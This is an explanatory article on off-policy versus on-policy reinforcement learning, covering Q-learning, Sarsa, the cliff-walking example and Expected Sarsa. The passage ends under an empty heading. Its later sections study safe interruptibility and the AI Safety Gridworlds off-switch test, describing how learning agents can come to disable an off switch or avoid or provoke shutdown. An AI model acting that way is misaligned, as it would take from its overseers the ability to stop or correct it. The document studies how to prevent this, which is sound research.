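# Off-policy reinforcement learning: how it works, where it becomes unstable, and how its safety assumptions differ from on-policy learning

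## Background: value functions and the policy that produced the data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, picks an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a set of probabilities, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

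In on-policy learning, the training data comes from the actions of the policy being trained, while in off-policy learning it comes from another policy, such as an older version of the agent, a human operator or an existing control system that kept logs. This matters because most of what an agent learns is an estimate of how well a particular policy would do, and a record of one policy's actions is only indirect evidence of how well another would do.

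### Returns and values

A toy problem from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is small enough to work through by hand. Five squares form a column. Entering the top or bottom square ends the episode. Entering the bottom square gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. In the three middle squares, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, the agent can move up or down.

The agent's aim is a large *return*, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

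$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight down from square 1 collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, so moving down would have no advantage until the agent reached square 3. With γ = 1, the return would be 1 no matter how many steps the agent took to reach the reward.

The *value* of a state, V, is the expected return from that state onwards. The value of an action, Q, is the expected return after taking that action in that state. Both depend on what the agent does afterwards, so both carry the name of a policy:

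$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\text{return} \mid \text{start in } s\,], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\text{return} \mid \text{start in } s \text{ and take } a\,]$$

Under a policy that always moves down, squares 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under a policy that flips a fair coin at every step, the same squares have values of about 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67. The environment and rewards are the same in both cases, but the values differ because a square's value depends on the policy the agent follows from there.

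The coin-flip numbers come from the *Bellman equation*, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. For a fixed policy π,

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

where R(s,a) is the expected reward and p(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s'. (The theory assumes that nothing earlier than the current state and action affects what comes next. A problem with this property is a *Markov decision process*.) For square 2 under the coin-flip policy, the equation becomes V(2) = ½ · 0.9 · V(1) + ½ · 0.9 · V(3). Squares 1 and 3 supply two more equations, and three equations in three unknowns have one solution.

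Action values obey the same kind of equation:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q_\pi(s',a')$$

In square 2, moving down is worth about 0.60 and moving up about 0.15 if the agent flips a coin for every later move. The state's value is the average of the two, 0.38. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the state's value, about 0.22 for moving down. With action values, an agent can tell which action to prefer without a model of where each action leads. It can also improve on the policy it has evaluated by taking the action with the highest Q in every square, which is called the *greedy* policy. Here the greedy policy is to always move down, so the agent can find the best possible policy in this corridor from the values of a policy that only flips coins.

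### Learning values from experience

An agent rarely knows the transition probabilities it would need to solve the Bellman equation, so it has to estimate values from samples. The most direct way is the *Monte Carlo* method, in which the agent plays many episodes to the end and averages the returns that followed each state. However, the agent learns nothing until an episode finishes, and each return includes the randomness of many steps, so the averages converge slowly.

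*Temporal-difference learning* updates after every step instead. When the agent moves from s to s' and receives r, it compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one. The gap is the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\delta$$

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The target, r + γV(s'), contains one real reward and one estimate. Updating an estimate towards a target that includes another estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

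Suppose all estimates start at zero, η is 1, and the agent walks straight down the corridor from square 1 three times. Each walk carries the effect of the reward back one more square. The first walk changes only square 3's estimate, which rises to 1. The second raises square 2's estimate to 0.9, because square 3's estimate is now 1, and the third raises square 1's to 0.81.

*Multi-step returns* carry it faster. The agent adds up n real rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

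$$G_t^{(n)} = \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With n = 3, the first walk alone would set all three squares to their correct values. As n increases, the update relies more on sampled rewards and less on estimates, and in the limit it becomes the Monte Carlo method. A common compromise, the *λ-return*, averages the n-step returns for every n, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each extra step.

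All of this supposes a table with one entry per state. A robot's joint angles and velocities have far too many combinations for that, so practical systems use *function approximation*, in which a neural network or other formula with parameters w computes the value of any state. The update then changes the parameters:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)\big]\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$$

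The gradient ∇ gives the direction to shift the parameters to increase V(s). The update treats the target as a fixed number, even though the target depends on the same parameters. Because states share parameters, updating the value of one state also changes the values of others, including states the agent has never visited.

### Two policies in one algorithm

Suppose we have a long log of the coin-flipping agent's walks and want to know the value of always moving down. Averaging the logged returns from square 2 gives 0.38, which is the correct value for coin flipping, but always moving down from there is worth 0.9.

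Single transitions are more useful. One transition in the log is a move down from square 2 to square 3, with reward 0. The corridor would have responded the same way regardless of who chose that move or why. The policy enters the Bellman equation only at the next action, where the learner can use any policy. For the always-down policy, the target is 0 + 0.9 · Q(3, down), which settles at 0.9 whatever the coin-flipper did in square 3. The learner can therefore use the log of one policy to compute the value of another that nobody has ever run, provided the log contains the actions this other policy would take. This condition is called *coverage*.

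This separation weakens with longer returns, because each additional real reward depends on another of the logged policy's choices. If the coin sent the agent back up from square 3, the two-step return from that same transition includes that move and is 0.81 · V(2), or about 0.73, even when V(2) is already correct at 0.9.

The *behaviour policy* produced the data, and the *target policy* is the one whose value the learner estimates or improves. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) defines learning as on-policy if the two are the same and off-policy if they differ. But the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) bases the distinction on whether the learner backs up the value of the action the agent selected (on-policy) or of some other action (off-policy). The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) bases it on whether the learner uses only the current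 policy's transitions (on-policy) or also those of earlier and other policies (off-policy).

The definitions usually agree, but they differ for an agent that learns only from its own latest step, explores with occasional random moves, and estimates the value of acting without those moves. This agent looks on-policy by the robotics survey's criterion because all its data is fresh, but it is off-policy by the other two because the policy it evaluates is not the one it follows. Comparing the behaviour policy with the target policy handles this case properly because what matters is which policy's value is being estimated.

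*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the *offline* setting as one where the learner has a fixed dataset and collects no more data during training. Unlike an ordinary off-policy agent, an offline agent cannot try an action to see what happens.

### How far off-policy?

The behaviour and target policies can be nearly the same or have almost nothing in common. If the exploring agent above has two actions and chooses at random in one step out of ten, half of those random choices will still be the greedy action, so its behaviour matches the greedy policy 95% of the time.

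A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, from which the learner draws its training batches, so the data come from many past versions of the policy. If the agent adds one transition per update and the buffer holds a million, the oldest transition in a full buffer comes from a policy a million updates out of date. This lag is called *staleness*. The buffer's behaviour policy is a mixture of the past policies, weighted in each state by how often each one visited that state. Early in training, the mixture may consist mostly of unskilled behaviour. If the policy stops changing, new transitions gradually replace the old ones and the data become closer to on-policy.

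Even PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard example of an on-policy method, is slightly off-policy most of the time. It collects a batch with the current policy and then makes several updates on it. Only the first update is exactly on-policy, because each update changes the policy. If PPO splits a batch into eight parts and goes over it four times, the last of the 32 updates uses data from a policy that is 31 updates old. PPO corrects for this with an *importance weight*, the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's, and it clips the weight to limit how far one batch can push the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classes PPO as on-policy, on the grounds that the weights only correct a small drift within one round of training. It classes a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a method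 for training language models) as off-policy because the variant samples from a deliberately lagged policy. This convention seems sensible, but no particular number of updates separates on-policy from off-policy methods.

### The algorithms in use

How an algorithm uses its value estimates largely determines which policies' data it can learn from. Q-learning, DQN (a deep Q-network, or Q-learning with a neural network) and Rainbow, an extended DQN, learn action values and act greedily on them. They need only transitions, so they can learn from old ones.

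Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than average, following the gradient

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

where A is the advantage. The expectation runs over the current policy's own actions, which is why these methods want fresh data.

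Actor-critic methods train a policy (the *actor*) alongside a value estimate (the *critic*), and Yang and colleagues distinguish two uses of the critic. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO compare each sampled action with the average return the critic estimates, which makes the gradient less noisy. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its successor TD3, and SAC (soft actor-critic), the actor learns by adjusting its actions to increase the critic's Q value, so the critic can train on old transitions while the actor keeps changing.

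Different fields favor different methods. Yang and colleagues report that GRPO and similar methods without a critic are the default for language models, and they found no SAC-style training there. In robotics, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) moved a TD3 policy from simulation to the Booster T1 in *FastTD3*. To their knowledge, this was the first documented success of an off-policy method on a real full-size humanoid. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) followed with a recipe that uses fast versions of both SAC and TD3.

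| Method | Whose data it uses | Policy it evaluates | Where people use it in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Transitions from any policy | Greedy policy for the current Q | Small tabular problems, such as Rawat's simulated fishery |
| DQN, Rainbow | Replay buffer of the agent's past | Greedy policy for the current Q | Research on tasks with a short list of actions |
| DDPG | Replay buffer | Current actor, which picks one action per state | Baseline in software libraries |
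| TD3 | Replay buffer | Current actor, plus a little noise | Humanoid robots (Seo and colleagues) |
| SAC | Replay buffer | Current actor, with a bonus for randomness | Whole-body humanoid control |
| Offline methods (e.g. conservative Q-learning) | Fixed dataset | Usually the policy under training | Simulated dynamic pricing (Rawat) |
| Sarsa | Current policy | Current policy, exploration included | Teaching and small tabular problems |
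| REINFORCE | Current policy | Current policy, through sampled returns | Language models, in variants without a critic |
| A2C | Current policy | Current policy, through a learned V | Baseline in software libraries |
| PPO | Latest batch, reused for several updates | Policy that collected the batch | Language models and robot control |
| GRPO | Latest batch, with several answers per prompt | Policy that wrote the answers, through their average reward | Default for language models |

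### Why use another policy's data?

The usual reason to learn off-policy is that the learner can reuse each transition many times. A strictly on-policy learner discards each batch after using it, which is wasteful when every transition takes a real robot's time and wears its joints. Off-policy methods can be useful even in simulation, where data is easy to generate. Seo and colleagues used one to solve a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours each on a single GPU. But they also ran many simulations in parallel, enlarged the batches and changed the critic, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of reusing data.

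There is less need to reuse old data when fresh data is easy to get. A language model can write many answers to any prompt without interacting with the outside world, and Yang and colleagues give this as one reason why methods without a critic work so well for language models. Reuse is still helpful when success is rare. They describe ARPO, a method for agents that operate computer interfaces, which puts a stored success back into the training batch only when every new attempt has failed.

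Another reason is that a lot of useful data already exists that the learner did not generate. Hospitals, schools and robotics laboratories hold records of decisions and outcomes, and Levine and colleagues present offline learning as a way to turn such records into policies. The learner can also use demonstrations from others. LUFFY, for example, mixes a stronger language model's worked solutions with the learner's own attempts.

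On-policy learning also carries risk because the learner has to act out its policy, including bad early versions, to learn about it. With off-policy learning, a trusted controller or a human can stay in charge while the learner estimates how a different policy would have done. A hospital could assess a new dosing rule from its doctors' past decisions before any patient receives a dose under it. Such an assessment depends heavily on the records. Rawat points out that interpreting the estimate causally requires more than giving the two policies different labels. The logged outcomes must be the outcomes of the actions actually taken, and the log must include whatever influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' results.

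## What Q-learning and Sarsa each learn

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of action values and update one entry after every step. Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. Rummery and Niranjan introduced Sarsa in 1994 as an on-policy alternative, according to Rawat. The update rules differ in one term, and that term determines which policy's values the table stores.

### The two updates

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s'. The updates are

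$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

In Sarsa, a' is the action the agent takes in s'. The name lists what the update needs: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning uses the highest value in the table for s', whichever action the agent takes there.

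For an example with numbers, take a robot that walks to the right along the edge of a cliff. Each move has a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and puts the robot back at the start, 13 moves from the goal. There is no discounting, so γ is 1. The robot is six moves from the goal, and its table gives −6 for moving right. It moves right, and in the new square the table reads:

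- right: −5
- up: −7
- left: −7
- down: −113 (−100 for the fall, then −13 for walking the whole route again)

These are all correct values for a robot that makes no more mistakes. But this robot sometimes explores, and its next move happens to be a random step down, off the cliff. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two rules now treat the earlier move to the right very differently:

- Q-learning's target is −1 + (−5) = −6, so the estimate stays at −6.
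- Sarsa's target is −1 + (−113) = −114, so the estimate drops to −6 + 0.5 · (−114 + 6) = −60.

Q-learning and Sarsa both count the fall against the action "down". Only Sarsa also counts it against the previous move, which brought the robot to the square where it made that mistake.

If the robot had moved right again, both targets would have been −6. The targets differ only when the next action is not the greedy one. The two rules are therefore identical for an agent that always acts greedily, as Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) point out in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. But such an agent may never find the best policy, because it doesn't try the alternatives.

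### Why the behaviour policy drops out

Q-learning needs only single transitions from the data, like the learner that worked from the coin-flipper's log. It gets the rest of its target, the maximum estimated value over next actions, from its own table.

To prove that the method works, *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate for one step. The cards sit in a deck in the order the steps happened, above a bottom card that holds the agent's initial guesses.

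To take an action in this game, the player searches down from the top of the deck for a card with the current state and that action. The player then flips a coin whose chance of heads is the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial guess for that state and action, and the game ends.

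Watkins and Dayan showed that after n steps, Q-learning's table holds exactly the optimal action values for the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach the real ones, so the values in the table approach the real optimal values. No card records why the agent chose its action. The steps don't have to be consecutive, so a deck of isolated steps from several agents would work as well.

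The behaviour policy still affects which steps the cards cover. If no card shows a step down from some square, the table's entry for that step stays at its initial guess.

### When the values converge

The theorem says that Q-learning's table converges with probability 1 to the action values of the best possible policy, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
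- The rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. (Watkins and Dayan also sketch an extension to undiscounted problems in which every episode must eventually end.)
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the learning rates η₁, η₂, … on successive visits satisfy

$$\sum_{i} \eta_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i} \eta_i^2 < \infty$$

The first sum must be infinite so that the estimate can move as far as it needs to from a bad initial guess. The second must be finite so that the random variation in rewards and transitions eventually averages out. A learning rate of 1/i on the i-th visit meets both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, and 1/i² fails the first because the steps shrink too fast.

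*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves that Q-learning converges, and the Lean proof checker verified the proof. The proof covers an agent that follows one fixed policy while learning about the best one. It uses a learning rate that depends on the total number of steps, because practitioners rarely keep a separate count for each state-action pair.

Real applications usually break at least one of the conditions on the table, the visits and the learning rates.

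Few real problems are small enough to store a value for every state-action pair in a table. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the values are represented in other ways. With neural networks, the estimates can grow without limit.

No finite run visits any state-action pair infinitely often, and rarely tried actions slow convergence. In *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, Chen and Maguluri (2026) derived a bound on Q-learning's error after a finite number of steps. The number of samples it requires grows with the inverse cube of the rarest pair's frequency, so halving that frequency multiplies the required data by eight. This is a worst-case guarantee, and they note that it is not the tightest possible.

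In some environments, visiting every state-action pair would also be unsafe. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) deliberately gives up this condition by keeping the behaviour policy within a set of safe states. On FrozenLake, a small grid of ice with holes in it, both ordinary Q-learning and the paper's modified version learned policies that reached the goal more often than the cautious policy that supplied the data. So incomplete data can be enough to improve on a policy, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the result is the best policy.

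Many practitioners also keep the learning rate constant so that the agent can go on adapting. Chen and Maguluri show that the upper bound on the squared error then shrinks quickly at first but levels off at a value proportional to the learning rate.

Sarsa needs all of this plus a condition on the behaviour policy, because its target includes the next action that policy takes. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa reaches the optimal values if exploration fades to zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. For example, the agent can explore with probability c/n on the n-th visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. If exploration never fades, Sarsa converges to different values, as in the cliff example.

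### Walking beside a cliff

The standard textbook comparison of the two methods uses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are the cliff. The rewards are the same as in the example above. The agent takes the greedy action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random, so the probability of a random move in a given direction is 0.1 / 4 = 0.025.

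The shortest route goes up one square, right along the edge and down into the goal, which takes 13 moves. At 11 of those 13 decisions, one of the four directions leads off the cliff. (Ten of them are in the squares directly above the cliff. The other is at the start, where a random move to the right goes straight over.) The chance of at least one fall is therefore

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{11} \approx 0.24$$

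This is a slight underestimate, because random moves in other directions send the agent on detours that give it more chances to fall.

Walking one row higher takes two more moves, but then a fall from that row takes two bad random moves in a row. Allowing for detours and restarts, the routes compare roughly as follows:

| Route | Moves | Chance of a fall with 10% random moves | Return with no random moves | Average return with 10% random moves |
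|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | 24% | −13 | About −50 |
| One row higher | 15 | 3% | −15 | About −21 |
| Along the top | 17 | 2.5% | −17 | About −22 |

Q-learning learns the route along the edge, which is the best one for an agent that makes no random moves. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. In the 500-episode textbook experiment, Sarsa's reward levels off at around −25 per episode and Q-learning's at around −50. Q-learning finds the better route but does worse during training because random moves keep taking the agent off the edge.

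Q-learning's reward during training can fall even as its greedy policy improves. van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues, in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, ran the same task and suggested that Q-learning first finds routes some distance from the cliff and then shortens them until they run along the edge. Each shorter route improves the greedy policy but makes the agent fall more often while exploring. Sarsa therefore looks better on training curves, although Q-learning's finished policy does better when tested without exploration.

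Whether Sarsa learns the safer route depends on how much the agent explores. A fall from the edge loses the agent a bit over 100 points, including the lost progress, while the higher route scores 2 points less than the edge route. The two routes score the same on average when about 0.8% of all moves are random. Below that rate, the edge route is better even for an agent that never stops exploring, and Sarsa's values will favour it too. If exploration gradually falls to zero, as in Singh and colleagues' first result, Sarsa's values end up the same as Q-learning's.

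### What each method assumes about later actions

Q-learning estimates the value of each action assuming the agent will follow the greedy policy from then on, while Sarsa estimates it assuming the agent will keep behaving as it does now, including its exploration. Because of this difference, the two methods can recommend different actions even when both sets of value estimates are completely accurate.

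Singh and colleagues give an even smaller example, with three states and two actions. In one state, one action is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it explores half the time, they are worth 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action becomes the better one. They also proved that, with the usual kinds of permanent exploration, Sarsa finds the best policy available to an agent that has to explore that much, which Q-learning in general does not.

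The right assumption depends on what happens after training. Q-learning's is right if an agent trains in a simulator, where falls do no damage, and its engineers then switch exploration off. The finished agent collects −13 per episode, and Sarsa's detour would add two to four unnecessary moves. Sarsa's assumption is better if the agent keeps exploring after training because its surroundings change. In that case, Q-learning's policy would lose about 30 more points per episode than Sarsa's. A constant learning rate also makes sense for an agent that keeps exploring. Singh and colleagues call it somewhat self-contradictory to explore forever with a learning rate that shrinks to zero, since the agent eventually can't learn anything from what it discovers.

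Sarsa's values account only for the mistakes that the agent makes during training, at the rate at which it makes them, so Sarsa isn't necessarily the safer algorithm. Suppose exploration fades out in the simulator and Sarsa therefore settles on the edge. If engineers then install the policy on a robot whose controller sometimes sends the wrong command, Sarsa's table will be just as wrong as Q-learning's, because neither accounts for the controller's errors.

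Slippery ground is a different matter, because it affects both methods equally. If the robot chooses "right" and slides off the cliff, the log shows that "right" led to a fall, and both methods lower the value of "right". If the robot chooses "down" at random, the log shows that "down" led to a fall, and Q-learning's value for "right" doesn't change. The robot ends up at the bottom of the cliff either way, but what Q-learning learns depends on which action the log blames. (The same goes for a human who overrides the robot's choice. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, build on this property of Q-learning.)

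A method can also take slips into account and still choose a route that risks them. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cliff grid of the same size in which the environment itself causes slips, with a probability of 2% in the row beside the cliff, 80% in the middle row and zero in the top row. A fall carries a penalty of 30. Ordinary Q-learning still favoured the route beside the cliff, because it maximises the average return and so accepts a small chance of a bad outcome if the shorter route makes up for it. Two methods that directly penalise risk moved to safer routes once the risk penalty was strong enough.

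Sarsa has no such penalty either. In *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025), plain Sarsa often visited the slippery parts of the map. In one scenario with low uncertainty, a risk-averse version had 35% fewer failures than plain Sarsa and 30% fewer than Q-learning, so plain Sarsa failed slightly more often than Q-learning. The cliff example shows that Sarsa accounts for the reward it loses by exploring, but it doesn't show any broader safety property.

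### Expected Sarsa

Sarsa's target is noisy because it depends on a single sampled action. In the example with the robot, most steps to the right give a target of −6 and a few give −114. *Expected Sarsa* replaces the sampled action with an average over all the actions the policy might take:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{b} \pi(b|s')\,Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

With 10% random moves, the robot's next action is "right" with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. The average value of the new square is

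$$0.925 \cdot (-5) + 0.025 \cdot (-7 - 7 - 113) = -7.8$$

The target is therefore −8.8, and the estimate for moving right goes from −6 to −7.4 whether or not the robot then falls. Sarsa's targets also average −8.8, but it takes many visits for the rare falls to balance out.

Van Seijen and colleagues proved that Expected Sarsa converges under the same conditions as Sarsa. In a deterministic environment such as the cliff grid, Expected Sarsa's updates have no variance, so a learning rate of 1 works. In their cliff experiments, it did better than Sarsa and Q-learning at every learning rate they tried. Sarsa came close in the long run only with a learning rate of 0.1. At high learning rates, Sarsa's values diverged, and its average return over 100,000 episodes was worse than over the first 100.

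The policy π in the formula doesn't have to be the one the agent follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Expected Sarsa can be on-policy or off-policy depending on which policy goes into the average. If π is the agent's own exploring policy, the method estimates the same values as Sarsa. If π is the greedy policy, all the weight falls on the highest value and the formula becomes Q-learning. (In practice the highest estimate is often an overestimate, and *Learning to Play* warns that Q-learning's values tend to come out too high for this reason.)

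Targets between these two can also be useful. An engineer might let the agent make 10% random moves in training but expect only 2% of its moves to go wrong afterwards. With 2% in the formula, the target for the robot's move to the right is about −6.6, compared with −6 for Q-learning and −8.8 for the exploring policy. The agent can then learn values for the conditions it will face after training, as long as the engineer has a good estimate of how its actions will go wrong.

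## Interrupted agents and altered actions

Human intervention can distort what an agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can stay indoors and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the trip earns nothing. If the robot's value estimates include these shutdowns, a trip outside is worth 0.5 on average (ignoring discounting and the length of the trip). That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers gave it the right reward function and wanted it to carry boxes.

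A robot that sorts too many boxes does little harm, but the same arithmetic favours any action that stops the human from intervening, such as disabling the off switch. An agent that loses a point on every step, by contrast, would gain from being shut down, so it could learn to provoke a shutdown.

### An interruption as a change of policy

If the human carries the robot indoors, the log shows that the robot tried to carry a box and received no reward, so the shutdown looks like a property of the outdoors. Orseau and Armstrong propose overriding the robot's actions instead. When someone presses the button, a separate *interruption policy* takes control, drives the robot indoors and later hands control back. The log then shows that the robot went outside, turned round and received no reward for turning round, with no failed attempt to carry a box.

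The policy that the robot actually follows is then a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a|s) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi_{\text{INT}}(a|s) + \big[1 - \theta\, I(s)\big]\, \pi(a|s)$$

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 in other states, though values in between are possible. θ is the probability that the call takes effect, so it measures how reliably the button works, not how often people press it.

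An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, even though people interrupted it throughout training. As training goes on,

$$V^*(h_t) - V_\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

where h_t is everything that has happened to the agent by step t, interruptions included. V* and V_π are the returns it could expect from then on if nobody interrupted it again, under the best policy and under its own. This has to hold for every I and every interruption policy, with some sequence of θ that rises to 1.

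Such an agent has no incentive to avoid or cause interruptions, because its values don't account for them. Safe interruptibility requires only this indifference. MIRI, a research institute where Armstrong held a post, describes safe interruptibility as one part of *corrigibility*, the broader property of an agent that helps its operators correct or replace it.

If an engineer trains the robot without interruptions and then freezes its policy, the robot has this property automatically, because a frozen policy can't learn from later interruptions. Achieving it is harder when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

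### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa value the robot's decision to go outside differently, again without discounting. Q-learning's target is the highest value available outdoors, which is 1 for carrying a box. The interruptions lower only the value of turning round, so going outside keeps its value of 1, which is higher than the value of sorting. Sarsa's target is the value of the action the robot took next. Half the time that was turning round, so the average target is 0.5, which is lower than the value of sorting.

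The proof for Q-learning is short because the convergence theorem for its table holds for any behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions change only the behaviour policy, so the table still converges to the optimal values for the uninterrupted task. If the agent's exploration fades to zero, its own policy becomes optimal for that task.

Keeping up the exploration takes some care. If the button always works and some state always triggers it, the agent never gets to try its own actions there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the interruption fail now and then. On the n-th visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and the interruption fails with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are at most 1. A free exploratory move needs both to happen. With m actions to choose from, each one gets a try with probability at least

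$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}$$

The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often. Singh and colleagues allow exploration to fade faster, as c/n, for uninterrupted agents. With interruptions, the product would then shrink like 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, so the agent might try some actions only a few times.

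With c′ = 1, the button would fail 10% of the time on the hundredth visit to a state and 1% of the time on the ten-thousandth, which is a drawback in an emergency stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these rates are designed for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step. If people interrupt the agent in a given state only some of the time, it gets enough uninterrupted visits even with a button that always works.

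Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa fails with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Or it can move to the second state and collect a reward of 1 on every step, which is worth 2. But in the second state, an interruption can make it take an action that pays 0. If that happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most

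$$1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1 - 0.5} = 1.75$$

Sarsa learns action values that include the effect of interruptions, so its policy avoids the state where people can interrupt it and earns a reward of 0.9 per step. That is 0.2 less than the best uninterrupted policy earns, and more training does not close the gap.

The fix, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe-Sarsa, changes only the update. The update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the next state, instead of the action the robot executed there. The interruption policy still controls the robot, but its actions are no longer used in the target. Expected Sarsa would have the same effect if it averaged over the agent's own policy, without the added randomness of sampling an action.

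### The off switch and the whisky

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested these ideas in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using neural network agents on small grids. They compared A2C, which is on-policy, with Rainbow, the extended DQN. They trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable.

In the off-switch test, the agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route runs through a corridor with an interruption tile. Half the time, the tile holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps, for a return of −100. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. Pressing it takes only a few extra steps, so an agent that simply maximises reward should press it.

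As the theory predicts, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow learned to ignore it. But Rainbow's result depended on which action the code recorded. The interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", and Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation so that Rainbow learned from "up". Had the code recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left from that tile often gets the agent nowhere. It would then have treated the interruption as part of the environment, and the detour to the button would have looked worthwhile.

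The whisky test reverses the roles. On its way to a gold coin worth 50 points, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points. Afterwards, 90% of its moves are random. With four directions, it then moves the way it intends with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325, and in each other direction with probability 0.225. In open space, it advances an average of one square every ten steps, so it loses about 10 points per remaining square instead of 1. Drinking the whisky therefore lowers its expected score unless the gold is very close.

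Rainbow drank it. Like Q-learning beside the cliff, it valued its choice as if no random moves would follow, so the whisky looked like 5 free points. Leike and colleagues then swapped in a Sarsa update and left the rest of Rainbow unchanged. This version avoided the whisky because its targets included the drunken moves. (They didn't run A2C here, because it doesn't explore by making occasional random moves and so has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.)

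Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, but Leike and colleagues had to switch them off for these tests. With three-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because each target included real rewards from steps it took while drunk. By the same logic, multi-step returns would make the agent's value estimates reflect some of the reward lost to interruptions. Whether a Rainbow agent ignores overrides therefore depends on a setting that engineers usually choose to speed up learning.

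### Which next action enters the update

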